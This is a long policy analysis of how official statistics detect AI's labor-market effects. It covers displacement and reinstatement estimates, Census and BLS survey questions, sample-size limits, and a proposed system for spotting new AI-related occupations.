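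The *productivity effect* comes from growth in output. If AI makes legal advice cheaper and clients buy more of it, law firms need more people for the tasks that AI can't do. The *composition effect* comes from spending that moves between industries, for example from oil refining, where wages are a small share of value added, to nursing homes, where they are a large one. The *substitution effect* is firms' response when wages change relative to the price of equipment, and it is usually small. Displacement lowers labor's share of an industry's income, and reinstatement raises it.

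Nobody observes displacement or reinstatement directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer them from the part of the change in an industry's labor share that prices don't explain. Suppose labor's share of an industry's value added falls from 60 to 57 percent, or by about 5.1 percent, while wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that firms can't easily swap workers for equipment within the same set of tasks (an elasticity of substitution of 0.8), so higher wages alone would have raised labor's share by about 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.4 × 10). Since the share fell by 5.1 percent instead, changes in the mix of tasks must have lowered it by about 5.9 percent. This calculation omits a further adjustment for workers becoming more productive at their existing tasks.

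They average this remainder over five years, count it as displacement if it is negative and as reinstatement if it is positive, and add up the industries. For the US economy the results are:

| Period | Displacement (% of labor demand per year) | Reinstatement (% per year) | Net (% per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48 | +0.47 | −0.01 |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70 | +0.35 | −0.35 |

For four decades after the Second World War, new tasks added almost exactly as much labor demand as automation removed. After 1987, automation reduced labor demand faster, especially in manufacturing, and new tasks added to it about a quarter more slowly. The net loss was roughly 10 percent of labor demand over 30 years. Productivity also grew more slowly in the later period, so higher output offset less of the loss.

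The remainder includes anything else that changes the labor share, such as rising profit margins in industries with less competition. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked it against other evidence and found larger gains in industries with more new job titles, by Lin's count, and more emerging tasks in O*NET. Autor and colleagues report that labor's share in the United States has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s. A standard model without tasks can explain a fall that large only if capital replaces labor much more easily than most economists believe. The task account therefore seems broadly right, though the size of each effect is less certain.

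For AI, the bigger problem is that the method nets gains against losses within each industry. If an industry automates tasks worth 5 percent of its labor demand and creates new ones worth 4 percent in the same five years, the calculation shows 1 percent displacement and no reinstatement. The figures in the table are therefore minimums for both effects. AI probably removes and creates tasks in the same industries at the same time. A software company, for example, may need fewer people to write routine code and more to review code written by AI agents.

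The method also does not separate AI from other technologies, and it is slow. It needs annual figures on wages and value added for each industry. A five-year window starting with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 ends in late 2027, so the first estimate is unlikely to appear before 2028.

### Why losses appear in the tables first

Agencies count people in new roles under old codes or in residual categories, so the monthly CPS can show a large loss of jobs within weeks without showing the gains in new roles.

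In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 workers, AI removes 90 jobs, and 90 people take up work that did not exist before.

| Code in the published table | Before | Jobs AI removes | People in new work | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 400 | −60 | 0 | 340 |
| Bookkeepers | 300 | −30 | +20, reviewing accounts that AI prepared | 290 |
| Software developers | 200 | 0 | +30, maintaining AI agents | 230 |
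| Office support workers, all other | 100 | 0 | +40, checking AI answers to customers | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | −90 | +90 | 1,000 |

A reader of the official table sees only the "before" and "after" columns. Employment falls by 60 among representatives and by 10 among bookkeepers, and AI is an obvious explanation for both. The 30 extra developers look like ordinary growth in software, and the 40 extra people in the residual category could be doing anything. Employment under the three named codes drops from 900 to 860 even though total employment is flat. An analyst would count 70 lost jobs and could not identify any new tasks.

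The published table understates the losses too, because the 20 bookkeepers who review AI's work offset most of the 30 jobs that AI removed. The calculation from labor shares would not help, because if the new jobs pay the same as the old ones and output hasn't changed, labor's share doesn't change and the method yields zero for both effects.

This pattern is likely to be common with AI, because Nordfors's résumé data suggest that AI skills are spreading through existing occupations. The Chinese job advertisements also show tasks changing within occupations as well as between them.

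Flat total employment isn't evidence of new tasks either. If the 90 people had become cooks and home health aides instead, the total would still be 1,000, but AI would have created no new tasks. Counts by occupation aren't enough to distinguish these cases reliably, because growth under an existing code may come from old or new work. The workers' own descriptions of their jobs could show which kind of work they do.

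### What employers report

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is the largest American survey that covers AI's effect on tasks. It samples about 1.2 million employers outside farming and sends each a questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. The Bureau added a set of AI questions from December 2023 to February 2024 and another from November 17, 2025, to February 8, 2026. It published results from the second set on May 7, 2026, three months after collection ended, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026).

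In that round, 18 percent of firms used AI in some part of the business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66 percent of these firms used it only to supplement or enhance tasks that employees already did. Among firms that had AI take over tasks, 71 percent said it took over a small number. *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (Jarmin, 2026), a Census Bureau presentation, puts the share of firms replacing workers' tasks at about one in four. This must mean one in four of the firms that use AI, since fewer than one in four firms use it.

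If 66 percent of firms using AI reported only enhancement, at most 34 percent can have reported introducing a new task, or about 6 percent of all firms. The true share is probably much lower, because many of the 34 percent likely reported only replacement.

Even an exact share would not measure how often AI creates tasks for people, because the survey question also covers tasks done by AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) let firms report that they had used AI to "introduce a new task not previously done by an employee". A shop whose chatbot now answers customers overnight could choose this option even if its staff have no new tasks. A hospital that has assigned a nurse to audit an AI system could also choose it, but only the hospital has created a task for a person.

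The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2024), a draft from December 2024, included a question on whether a business had created new tasks *for employees* as a result of using AI. This was the most useful question in the draft for finding out whether AI is creating work for people. After two rounds of test interviews, the final questionnaire instead combined replacement, enhancement and new tasks in a single question and dropped the reference to employees. The U.S. Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025), a note to OMB, mentions minor updates to the question on work tasks but doesn't explain why the reference was dropped.

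The final version also dropped the draft's "do not know" answer to the task question, although respondents often don't know. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the Bureau tested its AI questions in 2023, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and were unfamiliar with their company's technical plans. Large companies also refused to supply contacts for their separate sites, so one person answers for all of them. Someone at headquarters could easily miss a new task at one plant.

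Only about 16 percent of the firms surveyed responded in the 2023–24 round (roughly 164,500 businesses), and about 10 percent in 2025–26 (117,000). The Bureau weights the answers so that respondents match the economy by size, industry and state, but weighting can't correct for firms that ignored the questionnaire because AI didn't interest them.

### How much the wording matters

In November 2025 the Bureau changed its regular question on AI use from whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that the adoption rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in the year before the change, which implies a rate of about 9.6 percent by then. By the end of 2025 the rate was about 18 percent. Most of that increase probably came from the new wording, since firms are unlikely to have nearly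 doubled their use of AI in a few weeks.

Surveys with different wording and samples differ by even more. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, reports that 69 percent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia actively use AI. Its survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives ran from November 2025 to January 2026, when the BTOS figure was 18 percent. Weighting explains part of the gap, because most firms in the BTOS are very small and its figure rises to 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

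The Economic Innovation Group (EIG 2026), a policy research organization, gives other reasons why answers diverge. Respondents may not understand a technical definition of AI, or may not know that the software they use contains any. Firms that use AI all day and firms that tried it once both answer "yes". A question about new tasks has all these problems, and people must also agree on what counts as new. An accountant who checks an AI-prepared invoice might call that a new task or the same checking as before.

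In another 2024 paper, Bonney and colleagues found that about 27 percent of AI-using firms in the 2023–24 round had AI perform tasks that workers used to do, and that nearly 35 percent expected to do so soon. Jarmin's "one in four" two years later suggests that the expected rise didn't happen. But his slides draw on both rounds, and the group of firms that use AI has changed, since it is now several times as large. The evidence can rule out a large jump in the share of users that replace tasks, but not a moderate rise.

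The survey also counts firms, so a company with 20,000 employees that creates one new task adds as much to the new-task share as a company that reorganizes every job. The staffing questions have the same limit. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only 2 percent of firms had AI-related cuts in employment. Cuts were more common in firms that used AI in many business functions or had invested more in changing their operations. With both held constant, cuts had no significant link to how widely employees used AI for their own tasks. This suggests that job losses depend on how thoroughly a firm reorganizes, so the 2 percent could rise as more firms reorganize thoroughly. In the 2025–26 round, 57 percent of firms using AI had it in three functions or fewer.

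The Bureau plans to repeat the AI supplement. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 notice that also proposes moving several AI questions into the regular survey. These questions cover generative AI use, the effect on total employment and, for the first time, the effect on new employees, but not new tasks. The question on new employees should help track entry-level hiring, but a firm where half the staff have taken on new work could truthfully report no change.

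### What workers report

Workers know more about their own tasks than a company's accountant does, and the most informative survey of them so far comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter, including teachers, accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours.

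They found that chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4 percent of workers, including some who did not use chatbots themselves. For example, some teachers now have to work out whether a student or a chatbot wrote an essay. The American business survey would miss many of these cases because firms that report no AI use in any business function skip the question about new tasks. A private school that has banned AI could not report the hours its teachers spend enforcing the ban.

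Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent. Thousands of people had new tasks, but the official records of their jobs barely changed, so someone looking only at employment figures would see no sign that chatbots had created or removed tasks. Users reported saving only about 3 percent of their working time, and new tasks may have taken up some of that.

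The 8.4 percent should not be applied to other countries or to the whole workforce. Humlum and Vestergaard chose the occupations for their exposure to AI, and their last survey predates the spread of AI agents that can finish long tasks alone. The figure also counts people, not hours, so a teacher who spends ten minutes a week on suspicious essays is weighted the same as someone whose whole job is new. It is still the closest available result to a direct measure of task creation.

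American surveys of workers have mostly measured AI use. Bick and colleagues report that the share of workers using generative AI on the job rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026. Since August 2025 they have also measured use task by task, showing each respondent only ten tasks from O*NET because it lists thousands. The results are good evidence of which existing tasks workers use AI for, but workers cannot report a task that O*NET lacks.

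The next federal effort has much the same gap. On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) asked for comments on adding AI questions to the American Time Use Survey, in which people recount everything they did over 24 hours. According to the notice, reproduced in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026), the questions would identify whether people have used AI tools, for which tasks, how use varies between groups, and how it relates to time spent on work, study, housework and leisure. BLS wants to start in January 2027 and continue for two years, if OMB approves. Estimates come out after each full year, so the first results would arrive in 2028.

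Because the survey covers whole days, it could show whether people who use AI work shorter hours, but it is much less suited to finding new tasks. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement B*, interviewers telephone respondents and code each activity themselves. They record paid work as a single block of time, without the tasks inside it, so any information about tasks would have to come from the added questions.

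In a directive attached to the 2026 budget, Congress told BLS to track AI's effects, "including job loss, creation, and displacement", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). The think tank proposes an annual CPS supplement that would ask workers who use generative AI whether it has changed the type of tasks they perform compared with a year earlier. This would be a step forward, but "yes" could mean that a worker has gained a task, lost one, or spends more time on one she already had. Adding a box where workers can describe the change in their own words would fix this at little cost.

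| Survey | Who answers | Closest question to task creation | Can it register new tasks for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, 2025–26 | One person per firm, 117,000 firms | Did the firm use AI to introduce a task no employee had done? | Partly, because it also counts tasks that AI performs |
| Danish survey, 2023 and 2024 | 25,000 workers in 11 occupations | Have chatbots created new tasks? | Yes, but without the time spent on them |
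| Bick and colleagues, from 2025 | Workers nationwide, online | Did you use AI for these O*NET tasks? | No |
| American Time Use Survey, proposed for 2027 | People from former CPS households, by telephone | For which tasks do you use AI? | No |
| CPS supplement, proposed by the foundation | Workers who use generative AI | Has AI changed the type of tasks you do? | Only as an unspecified change |

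### Employment in exposed occupations

Most of the public argument about AI and jobs relies on employment counts. Researchers rank occupations by exposure to AI and check whether the most exposed ones have grown more slowly since ChatGPT's release. The evidence is strongest for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. It finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to other occupations, after controlling for firm-wide changes. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

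Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study in which job postings also fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall began in 2022, before the public could use ChatGPT. The researchers attribute it mainly to rising interest rates, and a separate 2026 study reached similar results. Software companies had hired heavily when borrowing was cheap, so they would have cut back even without AI.

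Both explanations are probably partly true. Higher interest rates explain the start of the decline better than AI does, but they explain less well why young people in exposed jobs did worse than their colleagues at the same firms. Interest rates could still have contributed to that gap, because a hiring freeze mostly affects young people, who don't yet have jobs as experienced staff do, and firms might have over-hired in the exposed occupations. The unemployment rate for graduates is weaker evidence than the payroll records because it covers every field of study.

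*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that AI strongly replaced labor in particular tasks but had only modest effects on total employment. Firms that adopted AI became more productive and hired more people, which offset the lower demand in exposed occupations. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, this is a productivity effect. It can preserve jobs without any new tasks appearing, so the finding is little evidence on whether AI is creating tasks.

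*Firm Data on AI* also supports caution about the size of the effects so far. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no impact on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Executives are well placed to know about layoffs but may be less aware of positions their firms didn't refill, which is where a decline in entry-level hiring would show.

None of these studies can show whether AI is creating work. As Brookings notes, they cover existing occupations, because those are the ones with employment figures and exposure scores. Employment in exposed occupations could fall whether AI was creating many new tasks elsewhere or none.

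### Exposure categories and ten-year projections

Exposure scores cover only listed tasks, so they can't detect new ones either. Anthropic (2026) proposed a score called "observed exposure", which rises when people use Claude for an occupation's tasks at work, and rises more when Claude does the task instead of assisting. It improves on scores based only on what AI could do in theory, but it also covers only listed tasks.

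On August 27, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) as part of its program that projects employment by occupation. A common official grouping should save researchers from choosing between rival indexes and make studies easier to compare. It should also make losses easier to track, since anyone can now add up employment in the most exposed group every year. It doesn't do the same for gains, because only occupations with codes have categories, and an unlisted role takes the category of whichever code its workers fall under.

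The Bureau of Labor Statistics released its *Employment Projections* for 2025 to 2035 the same month. BLS starts from current employment in each listed occupation and estimates how demand, technology and other factors will change it over ten years. Colleges and job centers rely on these figures to decide what to teach. The figures can be very useful for a declining occupation because they may provide warning years before the jobs disappear.

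The BLS projections cannot show new occupations separately because they describe the labor market of 2035 with the 2018 SOC, a list of occupations that OMB settled in 2017. New AI work can appear only as faster growth in an existing code, such as software developers, or in a residual category, and in both places it is combined with any losses from automation. A projection of 10 percent growth for an occupation could mean 10 percent more of the same work, or that AI will eliminate a third of the jobs while new tasks create even more. A college would need to offer a different course in each case.

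## A monitoring system that would give an answer quickly

The answers that workers write on survey forms don't depend on existing occupation codes, as employment projections and exposure scores do. The more workers in a new role a survey reaches, the sooner their answers could reveal it.

### How many workers a survey would reach

The CPS is the most frequent household survey, but it is small. According to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), the sample has 60,000 eligible households, the same as in 1981, although the population has grown by 61 percent. Fewer than seven in ten of these households now respond, and each respondent stands for about 3,500 people. The ACS reaches roughly one worker in 80 over a year. Dividing a role's size by these figures gives the number of respondents to expect:

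| Workers in the role | CPS respondents, one month | Margin of error | ACS respondents, one year | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.4 | Over 100% | 63 | 25% |
| 50,000 | 14 | 52% | 625 | 8% |
| 500,000 | 143 | 16% | 6,250 | 2.5% |

These are 95 percent margins for simple random samples. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) gives a formula that allows for the survey's actual design:

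standard error = √((α + βN)(x − x²/N))

Here x is the estimated number of people, N is the civilian population aged 16 and over, and α and β are constants that BLS fits for each kind of statistic. With the constants from BLS's worked example on unemployed men, the standard errors for the three roles are 81, 26 and 8 percent, compared with 84, 26 and 8 percent from the simple calculation. The constants for occupations may differ, and the example reflects the 2015 sample, but the sizes seem roughly right.

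Pooling 12 months of the CPS reaches only about 3.4 times as many different households as a single month, because BLS normally keeps 75 percent of the sample from one month to the next. Each household answers for four months, drops out for eight and returns for four more. A role with 50,000 workers would have about 48 different respondents in a year, for a margin of error of 28 percent.

Sample size is the limiting factor in the CPS. To include 30 people a month from an occupation of 5,000 workers, the survey would need to sample about 1.3 million households, 21 times as many as it does now.

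Occupation coding usually limits what the ACS can detect more than sample size does. Brookings used résumés and job postings to estimate that the number of people who maintain machines in drug manufacturing rose from about 26,000 in 2008 to 57,000 in 2025. At today's sampling rate, the ACS would include about 325 respondents from the smaller group and 710 from the larger, more than enough to show that the occupation had doubled. But coders scatter these people among mechanics, engineers and other occupations, and the public files contain only the codes.

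If the Census Bureau listed every title with at least 30 ACS respondents a year, the list could include a role with 2,400 workers if they all wrote the same title, or 4,800 if only half did. The sample would be too small to detect smaller roles or to give figures by state for roles of this size. A role with 5,000 workers would have about one respondent per state.

### Five parts of a faster system

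No single source can both find small roles and show that they are more than new names for existing work, so a workable system would combine five parts. The delays below are rough estimates, counted from when the work becomes common enough to appear in the source.

| Part | Input | Output | Likely delay | Main obstacle | Error it catches in another part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-in tabulation | Job titles and duties from the ACS, before coding | Quarterly counts of titles that the index lacks | 3–6 months | Confidentiality law | Advertisements that never led to a job |
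| Sampling of residual categories | Records under "all other" codes and a few fast-changing ones | Share of each code's workers who do new work | About 6 months | Staff time | New titles for old work |
| Fixed panel of job advertisements | Advertisements from the same employers every month | Number of employers that want each set of duties | Weeks | Jobs that employers don't post online | Roles too small for a survey |
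| Repeated worker interviews | Workers' accounts of their week | Tasks added and dropped, with hours | 6–12 months | Cost, small samples | New tasks under an unchanged title |
| Questions to firms | A short addition to the BTOS | Share of firms where AI added or removed employees' tasks | About 3 months | OMB approval, respondents who don't know | Changes that have nothing to do with AI |

The write-in tabulation should come first because the Census Bureau already has the answers. Each quarter, the Bureau would match every ACS answer to the title index and list any missing titles that are becoming more common. It should include answers that the autocoder handled with high confidence, since these can also contain new titles. Bureau staff already handle the text, but outsiders can't do this work quickly. Autor and colleagues needed a sponsor at the Bureau, worked in a secure federal data center,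 and could publish only after a confidentiality review.

Counting titles doesn't show what people do, so staff would read the duties on a random sample of 400 records from each residual category, and from ordinary codes that absorb many new roles, such as software developers. That sample would estimate the share of people doing new work to within about 5 percentage points. If none of the 400 people does new work, the true share is probably below 0.75 percent (3 ÷ 400). At three minutes a record, reading the sample for one code would take 20 hours. Some answers will be too brief to classify, so BLS could also ask employers to describe their "all other" jobs, as it did in 1996 and 2001.

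The panel of advertisements should follow the same employers every month. Otherwise, adding a job platform to the panel looks like new demand, as it may have in the last quarter of Rawat's sample. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, describes an existing public source, the National Labor Exchange, which an association of state workforce agencies maintains with an employers' group. It collects openings daily from company websites and state job banks, and researchers can use it. Private vendors rarely let anyone verify their methods.

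The system should use job advertisements only to identify possible new occupations, not to confirm them. Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which 18 to 22 percent of online listings were "ghost" jobs that companies never intended to fill. Postings for real jobs are also a poor guide to an occupation's size. BLS projected in 2025 that employment of nuclear technicians would fall by 8 percent over ten years, while Brookings found that postings for them rose by about 68 percent that year. Brookings regards the postings as the earlier and probably more accurate signal. BLS raised its next projection to growth of 1 percent, a far smaller change than the postings alone would suggest.

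Repeated interviews are the best way to find new tasks under old titles, but with small samples an old task can look new. Suppose 5 percent of an occupation has always done a certain task. A round of 22 interviews has a 32 percent chance of missing it, and the next round has a 68 percent chance of finding it, so the task would wrongly appear new 22 percent of the time. Requiring at least three workers to report the task in the later round cuts that to about 3 percent. If a task had spread from nobody to a fifth of the occupation, this rule would still detect it about 85 percent of the time.

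Interviewers should also ask workers when they started doing each task, how many hours a week it takes, and which tasks they have stopped doing. At the rate Mercor offers lawyers, one-hour interviews with 22 people in each of 100 occupations would cost about $160,000 a round.

The questions to firms would restore the words "for employees" from the Census Bureau's 2024 draft. They would ask whether AI led the firm to give employees tasks that nobody did before, whether it took tasks away from them, and roughly how many employees each change affected. Beech notes that the Bureau doesn't link its surveys of AI adoption to the quarterly wage records it already holds, which follow workers from job to job with a lag of four to six months. Linking them would show whether firms that report new tasks go on to hire, but not for which occupations, because the wage records list industry and not occupation.

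### Rules for reading the signals

If the Bureau tested 10,000 unlisted titles for growth and 5 percent passed by chance, it would have 500 false alarms. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier and requiring growth twice in a row would leave about 25, because the ACS draws new addresses each time, which makes the two results independent. This rule wouldn't work with the CPS, because BLS treats its samples as independent only when they are at least 17 months apart.

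This persistence rule also delays real discoveries. A role that doubled within a year to 5,000 workers would pass both tests only about one time in four, even if everyone in it wrote the same title. One that doubled to 20,000 would pass nearly nine times in ten. If that growth happened during 2027, the Bureau could list the role by about the fall of 2028, while the first count under a new SOC code would come in 2032 at the earliest.

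Requiring a title to persist doesn't screen out one that only a single large company keeps using. A candidate should therefore also need at least 20 unrelated employers, none of them accounting for more than a quarter of the advertisements or write-ins. The Bureau can apply this rule to write-ins as well as advertisements because the ACS asks for the employer's name. The rule would hold back real specialties with few employers, perhaps including AI safety researchers. These candidates should go on a public watch list, which would also provide the record of failures that is missing for earlier decades. All these thresholds are judgment calls, and the agencies should adjust them as they learn which candidates last.

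| Reading | Signals required |
|---|---|
| AI is creating tasks | Interviews or sampled records show new duties that take up paid hours, at least 20 employers want them, firms or workers attribute them to AI, and the pattern lasts two quarters |
| AI is only displacing tasks | Workers and firms report dropped tasks, employment or hours fall, and samples large enough to find comparable new work find almost none |
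| AI is doing both | Both kinds of evidence are present, and the net effect depends on the hours gained and lost |
| Nothing is settled | Only advertised titles grow, or only employment in exposed occupations falls, or total employment is flat, or the parts contradict one another |

Displacement without new work is the hardest conclusion to justify because it depends on not finding any new work. If an occupation has lost 5 percent of its jobs to AI and none of 400 sampled records shows new work, any new work there is probably too small to offset the loss. If none of 22 interviews shows any, the true share could still be as high as 13 percent, which leaves the question open. New work may also appear in a different occupation, so a national conclusion requires adding up hours across all occupation codes.

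In the hypothetical economy of 1,000 workers, the published table showed 70 lost jobs and no new tasks. Interviews should find the 20 bookkeepers who now review accounts that AI prepared but whose title hasn't changed. The sample of residual records should find the 40 people who check AI answers to customers, and write-ins and advertisements should find the 30 who maintain AI agents. Together, these sources would show that AI had removed 90 jobs and created 90. If those 90 people had become cooks and home health aides instead, the system would find no new duties and would show only displacement, even though total employment was flat.

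### How the actual proposals compare

Brookings' five strategies are for local colleges and workforce agencies rather than statistical agencies. The strategies are tracking announced investments, using private data such as job postings, mapping the suppliers of a new industry, consulting employers directly, and keeping lists of "in-demand" jobs from excluding new fields.

Tracking investments fits the wartime evidence that new titles follow spending. It could give a warning before any job is advertised, though some announced projects never go ahead. Consulting employers could reveal new tasks that job titles don't reflect. But the employers who talk to a college aren't a representative sample, and those who want a course have a reason to give optimistic hiring forecasts.

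The advice on "in-demand" lists addresses a problem that better detection alone can't solve. Massachusetts ties much of its training money to job placement rates, which a new program in photonics, the technology of light, can't yet have. Texas lets people petition to add emerging occupations to its list, and evidence from the five-part system would suit such a petition well. None of the strategies measures lost tasks, so they could help a college plan a course but couldn't help Congress judge AI's net effect. Brookings also suggests that BLS and the Census Bureau publish an experimental "frontier jobs" series based on job postings, which is the closest existing proposal to the advertisement panel.

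Bills in Congress focus on employers. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would cover listed companies, federal agencies and any private companies the Labor Department selects. Each quarter they would report how many people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they left unfilled. The department would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end, which is faster than most of the five parts.

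This bill has the strength of counting hires and unfilled positions, which a tally of layoffs alone would miss. But companies would supply industry codes, not occupations or tasks, so a report of 200 hires due to AI wouldn't show whether those people do new work. An employee who took on new tasks in her old job would count only if the company retrained her.

Employers also may not answer such questions candidly. New York began asking about AI in its mass-layoff notices in 2025, and *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice cited AI in the following year. Yet the consulting firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts. The two counts cover different areas and employers, but zero is hard to believe for a state as large as New York.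 Asking which tasks changed would probably get better answers, because companies wouldn't have to accept blame for a layoff.

State laws mostly add data on job losses. From July 2027, California will require employers to tell workers when AI causes a mass layoff, and the state will publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement. Connecticut's rules on layoff notices took effect in October 2026. New York's legislature has passed a broader bill that may require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on AI's effect on hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it.

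Another federal bill would let AI companies choose to give the Labor Department aggregated data on the tasks people use AI for, including up to two years of past data (Senator Warner's office, *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, 2026). The data would be most useful for detecting new occupations if it included requests that match no O*NET task. Because participation would be voluntary, the data might overrepresent companies with good news.

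The Labor Department also plans an AI Workforce Research Hub with BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. According to Beech, the hub would regularly analyze AI adoption, the jobs AI displaces and its effects on wages. That description doesn't mention new tasks, but the hub would be the natural place to combine the five parts, since no single agency holds all the inputs.

State wage records could remove the sample-size limit for employees. Employers file these records every quarter, and Beech reports that a growing number of states have added details such as job titles and hours. A role with 5,000 employees would then have up to 5,000 records instead of 63 survey respondents. But the records leave out independent contractors, and the job titles in them can be as misleading as those in advertisements.

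### Objections and replies

Employers already fill in many forms, but the questions proposed here would add little work. If each of the 117,000 firms that answered the last BTOS supplement spent two minutes on them, the total would be 3,900 hours a round. By comparison, a 2026 CPS supplement on gig work would take an estimated 2,400 hours, according to a notice summarized by PolicyRisk. Deciding whether AI caused each layoff would take much longer, and the Clarity Act accordingly requires that private companies' duties be proportionate to their size. The concern about burden is stronger for wage records. Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data* warns that differing state rules could burden companies that operate in several states and lower data quality. A common federal format would help with both problems.

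Privacy is a more serious concern because people answer the ACS under a legal promise of confidentiality, and a rare title in a small town could identify someone. Rounded national counts based on at least 30 respondents and 20 employers would reveal very little about anyone, but the agencies could publish nothing about roles that exist at only a few companies. Logs of AI conversations need stricter treatment because people type things into a chatbot that they would never write on a census form. Agencies should accept only totals by task from these logs.

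The objection about budgets is the hardest to answer. The Center for American Progress calculated that BLS funding had fallen by more than 20 percent since 2010 after inflation, and GAO, Congress's audit office, warns that falling response rates put the quality of the jobs data at risk. BLS and the Census Bureau estimate that adding a web questionnaire to the CPS, including testing, would cost about $60 million a year. Agencies that are struggling to keep the unemployment rate reliable will reasonably put that ahead of detecting new occupations.

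The five parts should cost far less than that. The pay for interviews would be modest, and reading 400 records from each of 50 codes would take about 1,000 hours. Staff, software and the advertisement panel would add to the cost. According to the Federation of American Scientists, BLS once had $8 million a year to measure green jobs, until the work was stopped. That program is a useful benchmark for cost, but it also shows how easily a separate project can be canceled. Tabulating write-ins as a routine step in ACS coding would be cheaper and harder to cancel, so it is the best part to build if money is short.

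Existing series would remain comparable because every new title would stay under its current code. The new series would have breaks, since a different autocoder could change which titles stand out, and people may describe their jobs differently on a web form than to an interviewer. For the CPS, the agencies propose to run the web version beside the official survey for about 18 months, with about 40,000 eligible households a month, and to publish its results as experimental. The write-in series would need only a less expensive version of this overlap, with the Bureau running the old and new programs on the same answers for a year after each change.
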